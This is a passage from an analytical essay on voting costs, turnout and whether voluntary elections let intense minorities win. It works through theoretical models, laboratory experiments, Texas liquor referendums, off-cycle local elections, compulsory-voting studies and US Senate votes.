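Suppose that everyone in the 600/400 example has an intensity of 1. The voting costs of A's supporters are spread evenly from $0 to $200, a density of 0.5% per dollar. Those of B's supporters are spread evenly from $0 to $100, a density of 1% per dollar. Multiplying each group's size by its density gives 600 × 0.5 = 300 for A and 400 × 1 = 400 for B, so B gets about 1.2 times as many votes as A. In a very large electorate with the same proportions, B is almost certain to win, even though A's supporters have 50% more at stake in total.

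An intense minority can lose in the same way. If B's supporters have an intensity of 3 but their costs range up to $300, compared with $100 for A's supporters, the two effects cancel. Each of B's supporters then counts no more than each of A's, and A wins.

A side's average voting cost is a poor guide to its density at zero. Suppose A's supporters have costs spread evenly from $0 to $40, an average of $20. One in ten of B's supporters lives next to a polling station and has a cost between $0 and $2, while the rest have costs of $50 to $60. B's average cost is more than twice A's, but its density at zero is 5% per dollar, compared with 2.5% for A. In a large enough electorate, B wins even if everyone cares equally. Extra polling stations that cut a typical A supporter's cost from $20 to $10 would help A only if they also brought more of its supporters' costs close to zero.

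The same weighting applies within a side. If the people with the most at stake work long shifts, few of them will be able to vote with almost no trouble, and their side's total intensity will count for less than it should.

This calculation also reconciles the theorem with Campbell's result. In the earlier example, 900,000 people prefer A and 100,000 prefer B. When voting costs everyone $15, B nearly always wins. If the costs are instead spread evenly from $0 to $30 on both sides, the average is still $15, but a few people now find voting nearly free. A then gets about 47 votes on average and B about 14, so A almost always wins.

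When everyone's cost is $15, the density of costs at zero is zero on both sides, so the theorem does not apply and the outcome depends on the lowest ratio of cost to stake. If only one side lacks people with costs near zero, that side has a weight of zero and loses a large election no matter how much it has at stake.

### Tiny turnout and voters who act from duty

In that election, only people whose voting cost is below one cent vote. This is the paradox of voting again, and it makes the model a weak basis for a theory of national elections.

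As in Campbell's model, a few people who vote out of duty would decide the result. If one person in 1,000 on each side voted out of duty in the electorate of 10 million, A would win by about 6,000 votes to 4,000, although B's supporters have twice as much at stake in total.

Duty has this effect because a person who enjoys voting in effect has a negative cost of voting. The theorem therefore requires that both sides include people with costs just above zero and that no one has a cost below zero.

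### When nobody knows how many people support each side

Turnout is higher if people are unsure how much support each option has, because a tie then seems more likely. Myatt (2015), in *A Theory of Voter Turnout*, worked out a rule of thumb for the case in which everyone has the same stake and the same voting cost:

turnout rate ≈ (stake ÷ voting cost) ÷ (population × width of the 95% confidence interval for support).

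In a city of 100,000 people, a typical opinion poll might show A's support at between 57% and 62%. If the outcome matters 2,500 times as much to each person as the trouble of going to the polls, turnout is 2,500 ÷ (100,000 × 0.05), or about 50%.

For a population of five million, the stake would have to be 125,000 times the cost, or $625,000 for a $5 trip. Hardly anyone gains that much personally from an election. Myatt, like Evren, explains the stake by altruism. If the right winner would bring each of the five million people $1,250, a voter reaches $625,000 by giving each of them only one ten-thousandth of the weight he gives himself.

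Uncertainty also strengthens the underdog effect, because people treat their own preference as a clue to what others want. B's supporters think that B has more support than A's supporters think it has, so they also think that a tie is more likely when B is behind. With costs spread evenly from zero, both Krishna and Morgan and Myatt find that the turnout ratio is then

√(intensity ratio × threshold),

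where the threshold comes from the expected split. Turnout therefore responds less to intensity than it does when support is known. If the two sides are expected to be equal in size and one cares four times as much, it votes at only twice the other's rate.

In the 600/400 example, the turnout ratio is √(3 × 1.5), or about 2.1. This is above 1.5, so B wins if its support is the expected 40%. But people decide whether to vote before anyone knows the true split. At this turnout ratio, B needs more than 32% support to win, although it should win with anything above 25%. If B's true support is 28%, its supporters have more at stake in total, but A wins.

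Krishna and Morgan prove that the utilitarian choice still wins almost surely when uncertainty is small, because the true split is then close to the expected one. Myatt emphasises that the tipping point is almost always in the wrong place. The two results are consistent. How much the misplaced tipping point matters depends on how often the true split differs enough from the expected one to fall between the two percentages.

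### Why the shape of the cost distribution matters

Myatt's stronger objection is that when turnout is 50%, the person who is just willing to vote has a real cost, so the number of people with costs near zero no longer decides the result. The result depends instead on how quickly turnout rises as people become willing to bear higher costs. The table applies Myatt's formula to four distributions. It shows how many times as much a minority's members must care, on average, for their side to become the favourite, assuming that the true split is the one people expect.

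| Voting costs | Minority of 40% | Minority of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 1 | 1 |
| Few people near zero (share with a cost below c rises with c²) | 1.22 | 3 |
| Spread evenly from zero | 1.5 | 9 |
| Many people near zero (share with a cost below c rises with √c) | 2.25 | 81 |
| **Utilitarian standard** | **1.5** | **9** |

Majority rule follows total welfare for every minority only when voting costs are evenly spread. If everyone has the same voting cost, the underdog effect cancels the majority's entire advantage in numbers. A 10% minority is then more likely to win if its members care even slightly more than the majority's, provided it has enough supporters to send to the polls. If many people have costs near zero, the underdog effect is weak, and a 10% minority that cares 50 times as much still loses.

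Myatt considers the second row more realistic than the third. If most people's voting costs cluster around a typical amount, few people have costs near zero, and at turnouts below about 50% each extra dollar people are willing to spend on voting brings in more voters than the last. Voluntary voting is then biased against the more popular option, and some minorities win because they care more per person than the majority, even though they do not have more at stake in total.

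Krishna and Morgan avoid this problem by holding stakes fixed as the electorate grows, so that eventually only people with negligible voting costs vote. But turnout is then close to zero. In Myatt's model, altruism makes turnout realistic, but it also brings people with substantial voting costs to the polls, and their costs may not be evenly spread in the way the theorem requires.

### How moderate costs can produce a coin toss

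In the first row of the table, a minority that cares exactly as much as the majority has an even chance of winning. Gersbach and colleagues studied this case in 2025, assuming that some people on each side always vote.

Suppose that one million people have $1,000 each at stake, 60% prefer A, and 1% of each side always vote. A has 6,000 regular voters and B has 4,000. Under Gersbach and colleagues' formula, if voting costs between about 45 cents and $3.64, there is an equilibrium in which each side wins half the time. When voting costs $2, each side gets about 20,000 votes, because about 14,000 of A's other supporters and 16,000 of B's also vote. With that many votes and an exactly even race, the benefit of voting is $2 for each voter, the same as the cost, so nobody gains by changing their decision about whether to vote.

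The limits of this range come from how the pivotal probability falls as votes increase:

- If voting costs more than $3.64, it isn't worthwhile even in an even race, because A's regular voters alone bring each side's total to at least 6,000 and make a tie too unlikely.
- If voting costs less than 45 cents, it is still worthwhile when all 400,000 of B's supporters have voted. B has no more supporters to send, so A pulls ahead.

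The range narrows as more people vote regularly. If 20% of each side always vote, it runs from about 45 to 81 cents. It disappears if A's regular voters outnumber all of B's supporters.

Moderate costs make a coin toss possible, but not certain. At a cost of $2, there is also an equilibrium in which only the regular voters take part. A then wins by 6,000 votes to 4,000, a margin so large that nobody else has a reason to vote. The theory does not determine which equilibrium people would reach. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that election designers should make voting either very easy or at least moderately burdensome.

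The advice to accept a higher voting cost depends on the regular voters being representative. In the model, 60% of them prefer A, the same share as in the whole population. If the regular voters were mostly older people and older people preferred B, B would reliably win when the cost was high. A very low voting cost is safer if both sides care about the outcome to a similar degree.

Gersbach and colleagues expect similar results if costs vary between people. But Krishna and Morgan's argument rules out an exactly even race in that case. If both sides expected the same number of votes, their supporters would have the same cutoff, so the same share of each side would vote and A would be ahead. A's lead could still be very small if nearly everyone had about the same cost.

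### Voting costs as a screen

Krishna and Morgan's theorem covers who wins, but not whether the result justifies the effort of voting. In *When Costly Voting is Beneficial*, Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2018) looked for cases in which a group is better off when voting takes effort, even after subtracting the effort voters spend.

In their example, one person would gain 20 if A won, and two others would gain 6 each if B won. If voting is free, B wins and the group gains 12. If voting costs 6, neither of B's supporters votes, since a pivotal vote is worth only 3 to each of them. A's supporter votes alone, and the group gains 20 − 6 = 14. A cost just above 3 would also keep B's supporters at home, and the group would gain almost 17.

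The cost of voting does more harm than good if B's supporters would gain 9 each. A is still the better choice, by 20 to 18, but voting would now have to cost at least 4.5 to keep B's supporters at home, which is more than the 2 units the group gains from the better decision.

Chakravarty and colleagues also found a general condition under which a small voting cost raises welfare when everyone has the same cost. It depends on the average intensity multiplied by the density of intensities at zero, which reflects how many people are nearly indifferent. If both sides have the same known number of supporters, a small cost helps when this product is above 1. If the number of people is even and each is equally likely to favour either option, a small cost helps when the product is above ½. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

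For example, suppose intensities are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. The average is $500, the density is 0.001 per dollar, and the product is only 0.5, so the condition fails in both cases. Now suppose half of the people are spread evenly between $0 and $100, and the other half evenly between $0 and $1,900. The average is still $500, but the density at zero is about five times as high and the product is about 2.6. A small cost now keeps many nearly indifferent people at home and leaves the decision to people with more at stake.

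In this model, a government should never fine people for abstaining or pay them to vote. It might want to charge people for voting, because a charge screens out the indifferent without wasting anyone's time. Krasa and Polborn recommended a subsidy because they assumed that everyone cares equally and that one side is larger. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the sides are evenly matched and that people care to different degrees, so the extra voters are mainly people with weak preferences.

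They also found that, for a given turnout, the utilitarian choice is more likely to win if everyone has the same voting cost than if costs vary at random. When costs vary, some people with little at stake vote because it is easy for them. A common cost has this advantage only when the sides are evenly matched. If one side is known to be much smaller, a common cost helps that side far too much, as the first row of Myatt's table shows.

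Charging people to vote would also bring back the problem of unequal costs. Chakravarty and colleagues give the example of the British Labour Party, which let people pay £3 to vote for its leader in 2015 and raised the price to £25 in 2016. They cite a commentator's claim that the higher price would mainly deter centrists, who were less passionate. But £25 is a larger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one, so the charge also selects voters by income and may keep out poor people who care a great deal.

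### When choosing without an election is better

If everybody already knows which side is larger and everyone has the same amount at stake, people learn nothing new from an election. Faravelli and Man (2020), in *Generalized majority rules*, proved that under these conditions, every voting rule in a large enough electorate is worse than choosing the option most people prefer without a vote.

Suppose all 1,000 people in the 600/400 example have $1,000 at stake, and their voting costs are spread evenly between $0 and $100. In a voluntary election, A gets about 69 votes on average and B about 52, and B wins about 7% of the time. A win for B leaves the group $200,000 worse off than a win for A, so the expected loss is about $14,000. The voters also spend about $730 on voting. Choosing A without a vote avoids both losses. As the electorate grows, the losses become tiny relative to what is at stake,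 though they don't disappear.

Faravelli and Man also show that when the larger side is known, many voting rules do equally well in the limit as the electorate grows. With 60% support, A almost surely wins a large election under any rule that requires it to get less than about 55% of the votes. The advantage of ordinary majority rule is that nobody has to know in advance which option is more popular. When support is exactly even, a voluntary election does better than choosing without a vote.

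Uncertainty about support strengthens the case for holding a vote. In Myatt's model with equal stakes and a common voting cost, A wins only if its support is higher than people expected. Suppose A's support is equally likely to be anywhere from 43% to 63%. Choosing A outright pleases 53% of people on average, and an election pleases 55%. If the range is instead 48% to 68%, choosing A pleases 58%, but an election still pleases only 55%. The election picks B whenever A's support is below 58%, even though A usually still has a majority in those cases.

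These comparisons assume that everyone cares equally. If they don't, an official who chooses without a vote also has to know how much each side has at stake, and people would have strong reason to exaggerate if asked. If B's 400 supporters had an intensity of 3, an official who picked the larger side would always be wrong, while a voluntary election with the same voting costs would be right 98% of the time.

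## What experiments and elections show about who wins when turnout is low

Krishna and Morgan's result requires that people be more likely to vote when they have more at stake, and that both sides find voting equally easy. Researchers can test this in a laboratory, where they set the stakes and the cost of voting. In a real election they can see how many people voted and who won, but they need other evidence to tell whether people voted because they cared, because it was easy or out of habit.

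### Small elections in the laboratory

*The Paradox of Voter Participation?* (Levine and Palfrey 2007) tested the turnout game in electorates of 3, 9, 27 and 51 people. As the game predicts, turnout was lower in larger electorates, higher when the race was expected to be close, and higher on the smaller side than on the larger one.

In *The Use of Strategy Methods in Experimental Pivotal-Voting Game*, Kuo and Wang (2013) repeated the nine-person version with 108 students in Taiwan. Members of the winning side got 105 points each and members of the losing side got 5, or everyone got 55 if there was a tie. Before each round, the students named the highest voting cost they would accept. The computer then drew each person a cost between 0 and 55 and cast a vote on behalf of anyone whose cost was within their limit.

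| | Three against six | Four against five |
|---|---|---|
| Minority turnout, predicted | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| Minority turnout, actual | 51.5% | 59.4% |
| Majority turnout, predicted | 37.4% | 45.2% |
| Majority turnout, actual | 41.7% | 52.0% |
| Turnout ratio, actual | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| Turnout ratio needed to tie | 2.00 | 1.25 |

The minority voted at a higher rate in both versions, but the majority was still expected to cast more votes. With so few voters, the minority could still do well by chance, and it tied or won 38% of the three-against-six elections and 60% of the four-against-five ones. Kuo and Wang compare these figures with theoretical rates of 15% and 27% and conclude that upsets were far more common than predicted. But those theoretical rates include only outright wins. With ties included, the predicted turnout implies rates of 37% and 52%, so only the closer race produced noticeably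 more upsets than expected.

Everyone had 100 points at stake, so a larger monetary gain can't explain why the minority voted more. Kuo and Wang think people enjoyed beating a larger side. Winning or tying made students more willing to vote afterwards only if they had been in the minority, and in the best fit to the data, a minority win was worth about 17 extra points. Depending on the measure, only 57% to 68% of the students followed the predicted pattern for closeness or for being in the minority.

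In Levine and Palfrey's larger electorates, people voted more than the theory predicts. They explain this with a model in which people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when they lose little by them. For most people in a large electorate, staying home is the better option, so their mistakes add votes. The same model can produce substantial turnout among millions of people, but that would hurt intense minorities. When a vote has almost no chance of changing the result, a person who votes by mistake loses only the effort of the trip, however much they have at stake. Passionate and indifferent people would then make the mistake equally often.

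None of these experiments varied intensity. A simple way to vary it would be to give each of the three minority members in the nine-person game 300 points to gain instead of 100. The minority would then have 900 points at stake in total, and the six majority members would have 600. In equilibrium, all three minority members would vote, and each majority member would vote about 55% of the time. Counting a tie as half a win, the minority's chance of winning would rise from 26% to only about 40%, because it has only three votes to cast. In such a small group, the utilitarian choice can be likely to lose even when everyone behaves as the theory predicts.

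### When the larger side votes more

Hizen, Kikuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic*, found the opposite of the underdog effect. They studied two-tier elections, in which people vote within groups and the groups' results decide the winner, as in a US presidential election. In the experiment, 168 students in Osaka voted in groups of 7 or 21 alongside two groups of computer-controlled voters. A win was worth 1,000 points to each supporter on either side, and voting cost between 0 and 200 points.

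In one version, all three groups had 21 members. Each student had a 35% chance of preferring A, while the computer groups were evenly split. Under a winner-take-all rule, theory predicts turnout of 37% among A's supporters in the student group and 30% among B's. The actual rates were 18% and 44%, so the ratio of A's turnout rate to B's was 0.41 instead of the predicted 1.22. A's supporters needed a ratio of 1.86 to expect a tie within the group, so greater intensity would have had to raise their relative turnout more than fourfold.

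The smaller side voted significantly less than predicted in 10 of 13 uneven elections under winner-take-all, and in 11 of 13 when each group divided its weight in proportion to the votes. The larger side voted more than predicted, but this effect was weaker and was significant in 4 elections under winner-take-all and 6 under the proportional rule. Both effects appeared abruptly once support moved away from an even split, so simply being in the majority or minority seems to have mattered.

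Hizen and colleagues estimated how this affected welfare. Where the same option led both in the student group and overall, the majority's expected welfare under winner-take-all was 14% above the theoretical level and the minority's was 23% below it. When both sides have equal stakes, an extra advantage for the larger side tends to raise total welfare. If the minority had cared three times as much as the majority, the same discouragement would have stopped many of the people with the most at stake from voting.

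Other laboratory results are also split. *Turnout and Power Sharing*, by Herrera, Morelli and Palfrey, broadly confirmed the underdog effect. But Hizen and colleagues report that the larger side voted at a higher rate in many earlier experiments. In one of these, from 2020, Faravelli, Kalayci and Pimienta repeated Levine and Palfrey's design with larger electorates on an online platform, and made people do real work to vote.

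Agranov and colleagues also saw higher turnout among people who expected to win. They ruled out risk aversion, regret and ethical voting as explanations, and suggested that people may enjoy voting for a winner. The students in Kuo and Wang's experiment seemed to enjoy beating a favourite. Both motives can change turnout when everyone has the same amount at stake.

Talking to other voters also seems to help the larger side. In *Communication among voters benefits the majority party* (Palfrey and Pogorelskiy, 2017), people could exchange messages before deciding whether to vote, either with everyone or only with their own side. Communication widened the majority's lead in expected votes. This makes sense if the majority's main problem is that its members leave the voting to one another, since talking lets them agree not to do that. Real voters talk all the time, so most turnout experiments,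 which use strangers who can't communicate, may give minorities too much of an advantage.

### Voting costs that thin the electorate

A voting cost might at least deter people with little to gain. Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026), in *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, tested a version of this idea with 76 groups of five people. In each of 25 rounds, everyone received 10 money units and chose how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled. In most groups, members then voted on whether to share the pool among those who had contributed at least the average, those who had contributed no more than the average, or everybody. They could also abstain.

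| | No vote, equal shares | Free voting | Voting costs 1 | Voting costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | – | 2.4% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| Average contribution | 3.88 | 6.99 | 6.44 | 5.12 |
| Average return from the pool, after voting costs | 7.76 | 13.98 | 12.16 | 8.47 |

Salahshour and colleagues had predicted that a small cost could help if it mainly deterred low contributors from voting themselves a larger share. That didn't happen, and far fewer people voted, although the share of votes that rewarded contributors did not fall sharply. At a cost of 3, groups with a vote got only slightly more from the pool than groups without one, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

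When voting cost 3 units, abstainers earned 1.84 units more, after voting costs, than active voters in the same group and round. When voting was free, they earned 3.48 units less. More people abstained after rounds in which abstaining paid well. Many abstainers presumably still wanted a rule that rewarded contributors but left others to pay for it. Turnout figures alone would make them look indifferent.

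The people who voted most often to reward contributors also contributed the most, so they had the most to gain from that rule. This fits the idea that people with high stakes keep voting. But they had raised their own stakes by contributing, and a generous or public-spirited person might both contribute and vote without calculating the gain from either.

### Liquor referendums in Texas

Texas lets towns, counties and parts of counties vote on whether to allow alcohol sales. These referendums are useful for studying turnout because the question is nearly always the same and the vote is usually held on a separate day, when people have no other reason to go to the polls. In *Voter Turnout*, an earlier draft of their article on group-minded voters, Coate and Conlin (2002) examined 363 referendums held between 1976 and 1996 in places that banned all retail alcohol sales.

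The average community had about 4,400 adults. Turnout averaged 36% but ranged from below 10% to above 75%. On average, 17% of adults voted for a change and 19% voted against it. Voters approved 150 of the changes and rejected 213.

Coate and Conlin fitted their model to the votes and estimated that 55% of adults favoured change on average. Turnout was 31% among supporters and 42% among opponents. If the average voting cost was $15, change was worth about $7 to each supporter and avoiding it was worth about $11 to each opponent. Per 100 adults, supporters therefore had about $400 at stake and opponents about $500. Change would have won in the average community if everyone had voted, but it narrowly lost with voluntary voting. If these estimates are correct, that was the right result by the utilitarian standard.

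The results of individual referendums were less encouraging. By Coate and Conlin's count, all 110 places where supporters had more at stake in total voted for change, but so did 49 places where opponents had more at stake. (The figures total 159, nine more than the number of approvals given elsewhere in the draft.) Opponents' greater intensity raised their turnout, but not always by enough to defeat the change.

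This kind of error follows from the model, in which the turnout ratio is only the square root of the intensity ratio. The estimates of $11 and $7 give an intensity ratio of about 1.56, whose square root is 1.25. Change should then pass only if more than 61% of people support it, but it passes with more than about 56%. Whenever opponents care more, the only possible error is to approve a change that should have failed. The 110 correct approvals are therefore weak evidence on whether turnout follows intensity in practice, because they are automatically correct under the model.

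Coate and Conlin compared their group model with two simpler ones. In the first, people vote to express how much they care, so turnout rises in direct proportion to intensity and the side with more at stake always gets more votes. In the second, people are more likely to vote if they expect many others to agree with them. The group model fitted the data significantly better than either. Turnout in Texas therefore seems to have responded to intensity, but not strongly enough to ensure that the side with more at stake always won.

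Models in which people calculate their own chance of deciding the result fit the evidence less well. In *The performance of pivotal-voter models in small-scale elections*, a later study of the same referendums, Coate, Conlin and Moro (2008) found that such a model could explain how many people voted but not how lopsided the results were. At average turnout, a community of average size casts about 1,600 votes. For that many people to vote in the hope of deciding the result, both sides must expect an almost even race, and the typical margin, due to chance, would be about 30 votes. The average margin in the referendums was 25% of the votes cast, or about 400 votes in a community of that size.

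Krishna and Morgan's proof assumes that people make exactly this calculation, which seems to fail here even among a few thousand neighbours.

Coate and Conlin also found that only 39 of the 363 referendums were worth holding once they included the effort of voting.

### Local elections held on their own day

Many American cities and school districts hold elections on days with no national contest, when turnout is typically about half as high. The political scientist Sarah Anzia has argued that this timing helps organised groups, whose members vote whatever the date.

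Suppose a school district has 10,000 eligible voters, including 500 teachers and members of their households, and that 80% of this group always vote. If the district holds its election separately and 15% of everyone else votes, the group casts 400 of the 1,825 votes, or 22%. If holding it alongside other elections brings out 55% of everyone else, the group's share falls to 7%. The group is a minority of voters in both cases, but 22% is often enough to decide which candidate wins when other voters divide fairly evenly.

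In a 2011 study, Anzia found that districts with separate elections paid experienced teachers over 3% more than districts with shared ones. Districts that choose separate elections might differ in other ways, so she also studied a 2006 Texas law that forced about a fifth of the state's school districts to move to the national election day. After the move, those districts gave teachers smaller raises. Because the law imposed the change, the Texas result is stronger evidence that the date itself mattered.

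Teachers have more at stake in their pay than the average taxpayer does, but that alone doesn't make a raise the utilitarian choice. If each of the 500 teachers gains $1,900 and each of the other 9,500 people pays $100, the total gain and the total loss are both $950,000. The intensity ratio and the threshold are both 19. They are equal in any straight transfer of money, because one side gains what the other loses. Whether the raise is worthwhile depends on other things, such as whether better pay improves teaching, who needs the money more and what harm the taxes do. Anzia's findings show that low turnout gave an intense minority more influence, but they don't show whether the minority deserved that influence.

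Later research suggests that organised groups are only part of the explanation. In a 2018 study, Vladimir Kogan, Stéphane Lavertu and Zachary Peskowitz used records of who voted in more than 10,000 school tax referendums. Election timing changed the share of voters who belonged to powerful interest groups, but usually too little to affect the result much. Timing had a much larger effect on the age of the electorate, and older people were most overrepresented in low-turnout special elections. Most of them have no children at school. They may care a great deal about property taxes, but they also vote more than young people on most other questions, which suggests that they vote out of habit or because it is convenient.

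In 2022, Zoltan Hajnal, Kogan and Agustin Markarian found that when Californian cities moved their elections to the same day as state or national elections, their voters became considerably more representative by race, age and party. The improvement was largest in presidential election years. A representative electorate removes the advantage of people who find voting easy, but it also removes the advantage of people who care most about local matters, because someone who has come to choose a president can fill in the rest of the ballot with little extra effort.

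In 2001 Texas required liquor referendums to take place on one of four shared election dates, to save money. Coate and Conlin warned that this might lead more changes to pass even though opponents had more to lose than supporters had to gain. They estimated that most people in the average community mildly favoured change, so an election that brings in many voters who care little about the issue would tend to approve it.

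### What happened when voting became compulsory

Compulsory voting should add people who care little if low turnout mainly reflects low stakes, but people with as much to gain as anyone else if low turnout mainly reflects how hard voting is. According to *Does mandatory voting lead to more informed voting?*, 21 countries have compulsory voting laws, and most enforce them with fines. Brazil can also suspend passport privileges, and Bolivia can freeze bank accounts.

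Australia's experience supports the second view. Its states made voting compulsory at different times in the early twentieth century, so the political scientist Anthony Fowler could compare states that had made the change with those that hadn't yet. In a 2013 study, he found that before the change, wealthy Australians voted at much higher rates than working-class ones. Compulsion raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's vote share by 7 to 10 points. If about 90% of people then voted, Labor's share must have been roughly 26 to 38 points higher among the new voters than among the existing ones. Fowler also found that pension spending rose relative to that of other rich countries.

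He did not measure how much the new voters cared. But a pension is worth more to someone without savings than to someone well off, so it is unlikely that working-class Australians had stayed home because they had less at stake.

The Swiss canton of Vaud made a similar change, fining people between 1925 and 1948 for missing federal referendums. Michael Bechtel, Dominik Hangartner and Lukas Schmid found that compulsion raised turnout by about 30 percentage points and support for left-wing positions by up to 20. Turnout returned to its old level soon after the fines ended, so two decades of regular voting had evidently not created a habit strong enough to last without a penalty.

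Higher turnout may matter less in Switzerland today. Meir cites research by Leininger and Heyne suggesting that it would probably not change referendum results, although it would make the public more willing to accept them.

Austria's nine states introduced and repealed compulsory voting at different times, and Mitchell Hoffman, Gianmarco León and María Lombardi used these changes to study elections from 1949 to 2010. Compulsory voting raised turnout by about 10 percentage points, but they found no effect on election results or on the level or composition of public spending. The additional voters were more likely to have no party loyalty, little interest in politics and little political knowledge.

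We would expect this if abstainers cared less, as Ely believed. But the Austrian results are weak evidence that voluntary voting protects intense minorities, because that protection should sometimes change who wins. They better fit Kaplow and Kominers's case of representative turnout, since the people who stayed home cared less about politics but seem to have divided between the parties much as everyone else did.

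After Peru reduced its fine for not voting, León (2017) ran an experiment in which he told some people about the change and compared their turnout with that of others. Those who stopped voting tended to be politically moderate, less interested in politics and less informed. A small penalty had been bringing people with weak preferences to the polls, as one would expect from Chakravarty and colleagues' model.

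Penalties for not voting can also make the people who vote less representative. Brazilians must vote from the age of 18 until they turn 70. In 2016, Gabriel Cepaluni and F. Daniel Hidalgo compared people just above and below these ages, using records on 140 million citizens. The legal duty raised turnout among better-educated people at least twice as much as among less educated people, widening the turnout gap that compulsory voting is usually meant to close. Their explanation is that losing access to a passport or a public-sector job matters mainly to the middle and upper classes.

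The two large effects come from places and periods where class strongly divided both voters and parties. In Austria, compulsion added fewer voters, and they had weaker party ties. The effect of compulsion seems to depend less on how many people it adds than on whether they disagree with those who already vote.

### Telling high stakes from low costs

Coate and Conlin never observed how much Texans had at stake. They inferred it from turnout, on the assumption that both sides faced the same range of voting costs. Suppose instead that both sides cared equally but opponents found voting easier, perhaps because churches gave their members lifts to the polls. If costs can differ, the turnout ratio in the model becomes

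√(intensity ratio × cost ratio),

where the cost ratio is the highest voting cost among supporters divided by the highest among opponents. The data can't separate the two ratios. If opponents care 1.56 times as much and costs are equal, their turnout advantage is the same as if both sides care equally and opponents' costs run up to $19 while supporters' run up to $30.

The opponents' narrow win in the average community is the right outcome under the first explanation and the wrong one under the second, as in the two versions of the 600/400 example.

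Surveys help only a little in measuring how much people have at stake in an election. The Austrian and Peruvian studies found that reluctant voters were less interested in politics, but interest is an imperfect measure of stakes. For example, a tenant may pay no attention to a council election that will determine her rent.

Better evidence comes from comparing similar people who differ in what they stand to gain. Terry Moe made this comparison in a 2006 study of California school board elections. Teachers who lived and worked in the same district voted at much higher rates than teachers who lived there but taught elsewhere. Both groups had similar educations and jobs, but only the first was helping to choose its own employer. Some of the gap may come from unions, which have more reason to contact teachers who work in the district. Even so, this is among the clearest signs that people vote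 more when they have more at stake.

Andrew Hall and Jesse Yoder reached a similar conclusion about homeowners in 2022 by linking property records to voting records for more than 18 million people in Ohio and North Carolina. People voted substantially more in local elections after buying a home, and the increase was larger for more expensive homes. The increase almost doubled when a zoning question, which can affect property values, was on the ballot. A general sense of civic duty would not explain why the same people responded so strongly to zoning.

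The evidence that the effort of voting affects turnout is at least as strong. In a 2020 study, Enrico Cantoni compared American neighbours on opposite sides of a precinct boundary, who had different polling places. An extra quarter of a mile to the polling place reduced the number of votes by 2% to 5%. In non-presidential elections, the effect was about three times as large in areas with many ethnic-minority residents. Living slightly farther from a polling place doesn't change what anyone has at stake, so this loss of votes distorts the result without reflecting any difference in voters' stakes.

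Age differences in turnout are harder to interpret. The US Census Bureau put turnout in the 2020 presidential election at 76% among people aged 65 to 74 and 51% among those aged 18 to 24. Retired people depend heavily on public pensions and health care, but young people will live with the results of many decisions for longer. Young people also move house more often and have to register again. The turnout figures don't show how much of the 25-point gap comes from each cause. Meir notes similarly large differences by age, race and social position in participatory budgeting.

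Even a study that measures stakes well may measure only one side's. Hall and Yoder showed that homeowners turn out when zoning threatens the value of their homes. A rule that blocks new housing also harms the people who would have moved into it, and their total loss may exceed what the homeowners have at stake. Many of them live in another town and can't vote there, so turnout doesn't reflect their stakes.

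## How intense minorities move elected politicians: studies from 2014 to 2022

In a referendum on one question, an intense minority can win only if enough of the majority stays home. But legislators decide most policies, and a minority can win them over even if everybody votes, because an election bundles many issues into one choice. Someone who likes one candidate's tax policy and the other's gun policy has to decide which matters more. The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued in 2008 that politicians can therefore ignore most people's wishes on issues that few consider important. Voters who choose a candidate on one issue alone are harder to ignore.

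### Seventy against thirty

Suppose 100 people all vote in an election between two candidates. Seventy of them mildly support a new gun law and 30 strongly oppose it. Both groups are evenly divided on everything else, so each candidate would get 50 votes if both took the same position on the law. One candidate backs the law and the other opposes it.

| | 70 supporters of the law | 30 opponents of the law |
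|---|---|---|
| Prefer the candidate who backs the law, judging by other issues | 35 | 15 |
| Prefer the candidate who opposes it, judging by other issues | 35 | 15 |
| Switch candidates because of the law | 2 | 6 |
| Effect on the candidate who backs the law | Gains 2 votes | Loses 6 votes |

The candidate who backs the law loses by 46 votes to 54. Each candidate does better by opposing the law, whatever the other does, so both oppose it even though 70% of voters want it.

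The law's opponents prevail if they are more than 2.33 (70/30) times as likely to switch as its supporters. This is the threshold from the two-ratio test, applied to switching instead of turnout. Here 40% of the opponents and about 6% of the supporters switch, making opponents 7 times as likely to do so. As with turnout, the minority's influence is limited, because the candidate has only 15 votes to lose among the law's opponents. If more than 15 of the other candidate's 35 pro-law voters would switch, backing the law gains more votes than it loses, however strongly the opponents feel.

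In a referendum, people would vote on the law alone, and at full turnout it would pass by 70 to 30. Some American states let citizens put proposals on the ballot. In *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019) doubt that this reliably gives majorities what they want, because single-issue voters may also be more willing to organise a petition and to vote.

### How senators vote before an election

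Bouton and colleagues modelled a politician who votes on the same issue early and late in her term and then faces re-election. She cares about both re-election and policy, and voters remember her later vote better. Suppose she favours gun control and would give up as much as 2 percentage points of her chance of re-election to vote for it. If siding with gun owners would raise that chance by 1 point early in the term and 3 points late in it, she supports gun control early and opposes it late. She would support it both times if the gun-rights minority were a third as large and oppose it both times if the minority were three times as large, so she changes sides only when the minority is of intermediate size.

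The US Senate is a good place to test this because senators serve six-year terms and a third of the seats are up for election every two years. *Guns and Votes* (2014), an earlier version of the study, covered only gun laws. The 2019 version added the environment and reproductive rights. Bouton and colleagues took their lists of votes from campaign groups and compared senators in the last two years of a term with those in the first four. They also compared each senator's votes at different points in a term, which removes fixed differences between senators.

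| | Democrats on guns | Republicans on the environment | Both parties on reproductive rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes studied | 15, from 1994 to 2012 | 397, from 1971 to 2012 | 51, from 1997 to 2012 |
| Change near re-election, comparing senators | 7.0 to 8.5 points towards gun rights | 1.7 to 2.2 points towards protection | None detected |
| Change near re-election, same senator | About 10 points | 1.3 to 1.4 points | None detected |
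| Usual gap between the parties | 42 points | 38 points | 72 points |

An approaching election closed about a quarter of the gap between the parties on guns, but only about a twentieth of it on the environment. The environmental result is also statistically weaker when senators are compared only with themselves. Republicans did not change on guns, and Democrats did not change on the environment, as one would expect if each party already agreed with the intense minority on that issue.

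Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, voted for gun rights only once in the period, in 2008. It was the only gun vote that fell in the last two years of one of his terms. The Republican example, Wayne Allard of Colorado, fits the pattern less closely. He took the environmental side in 10 of 108 votes, some of them in the middle of a term.

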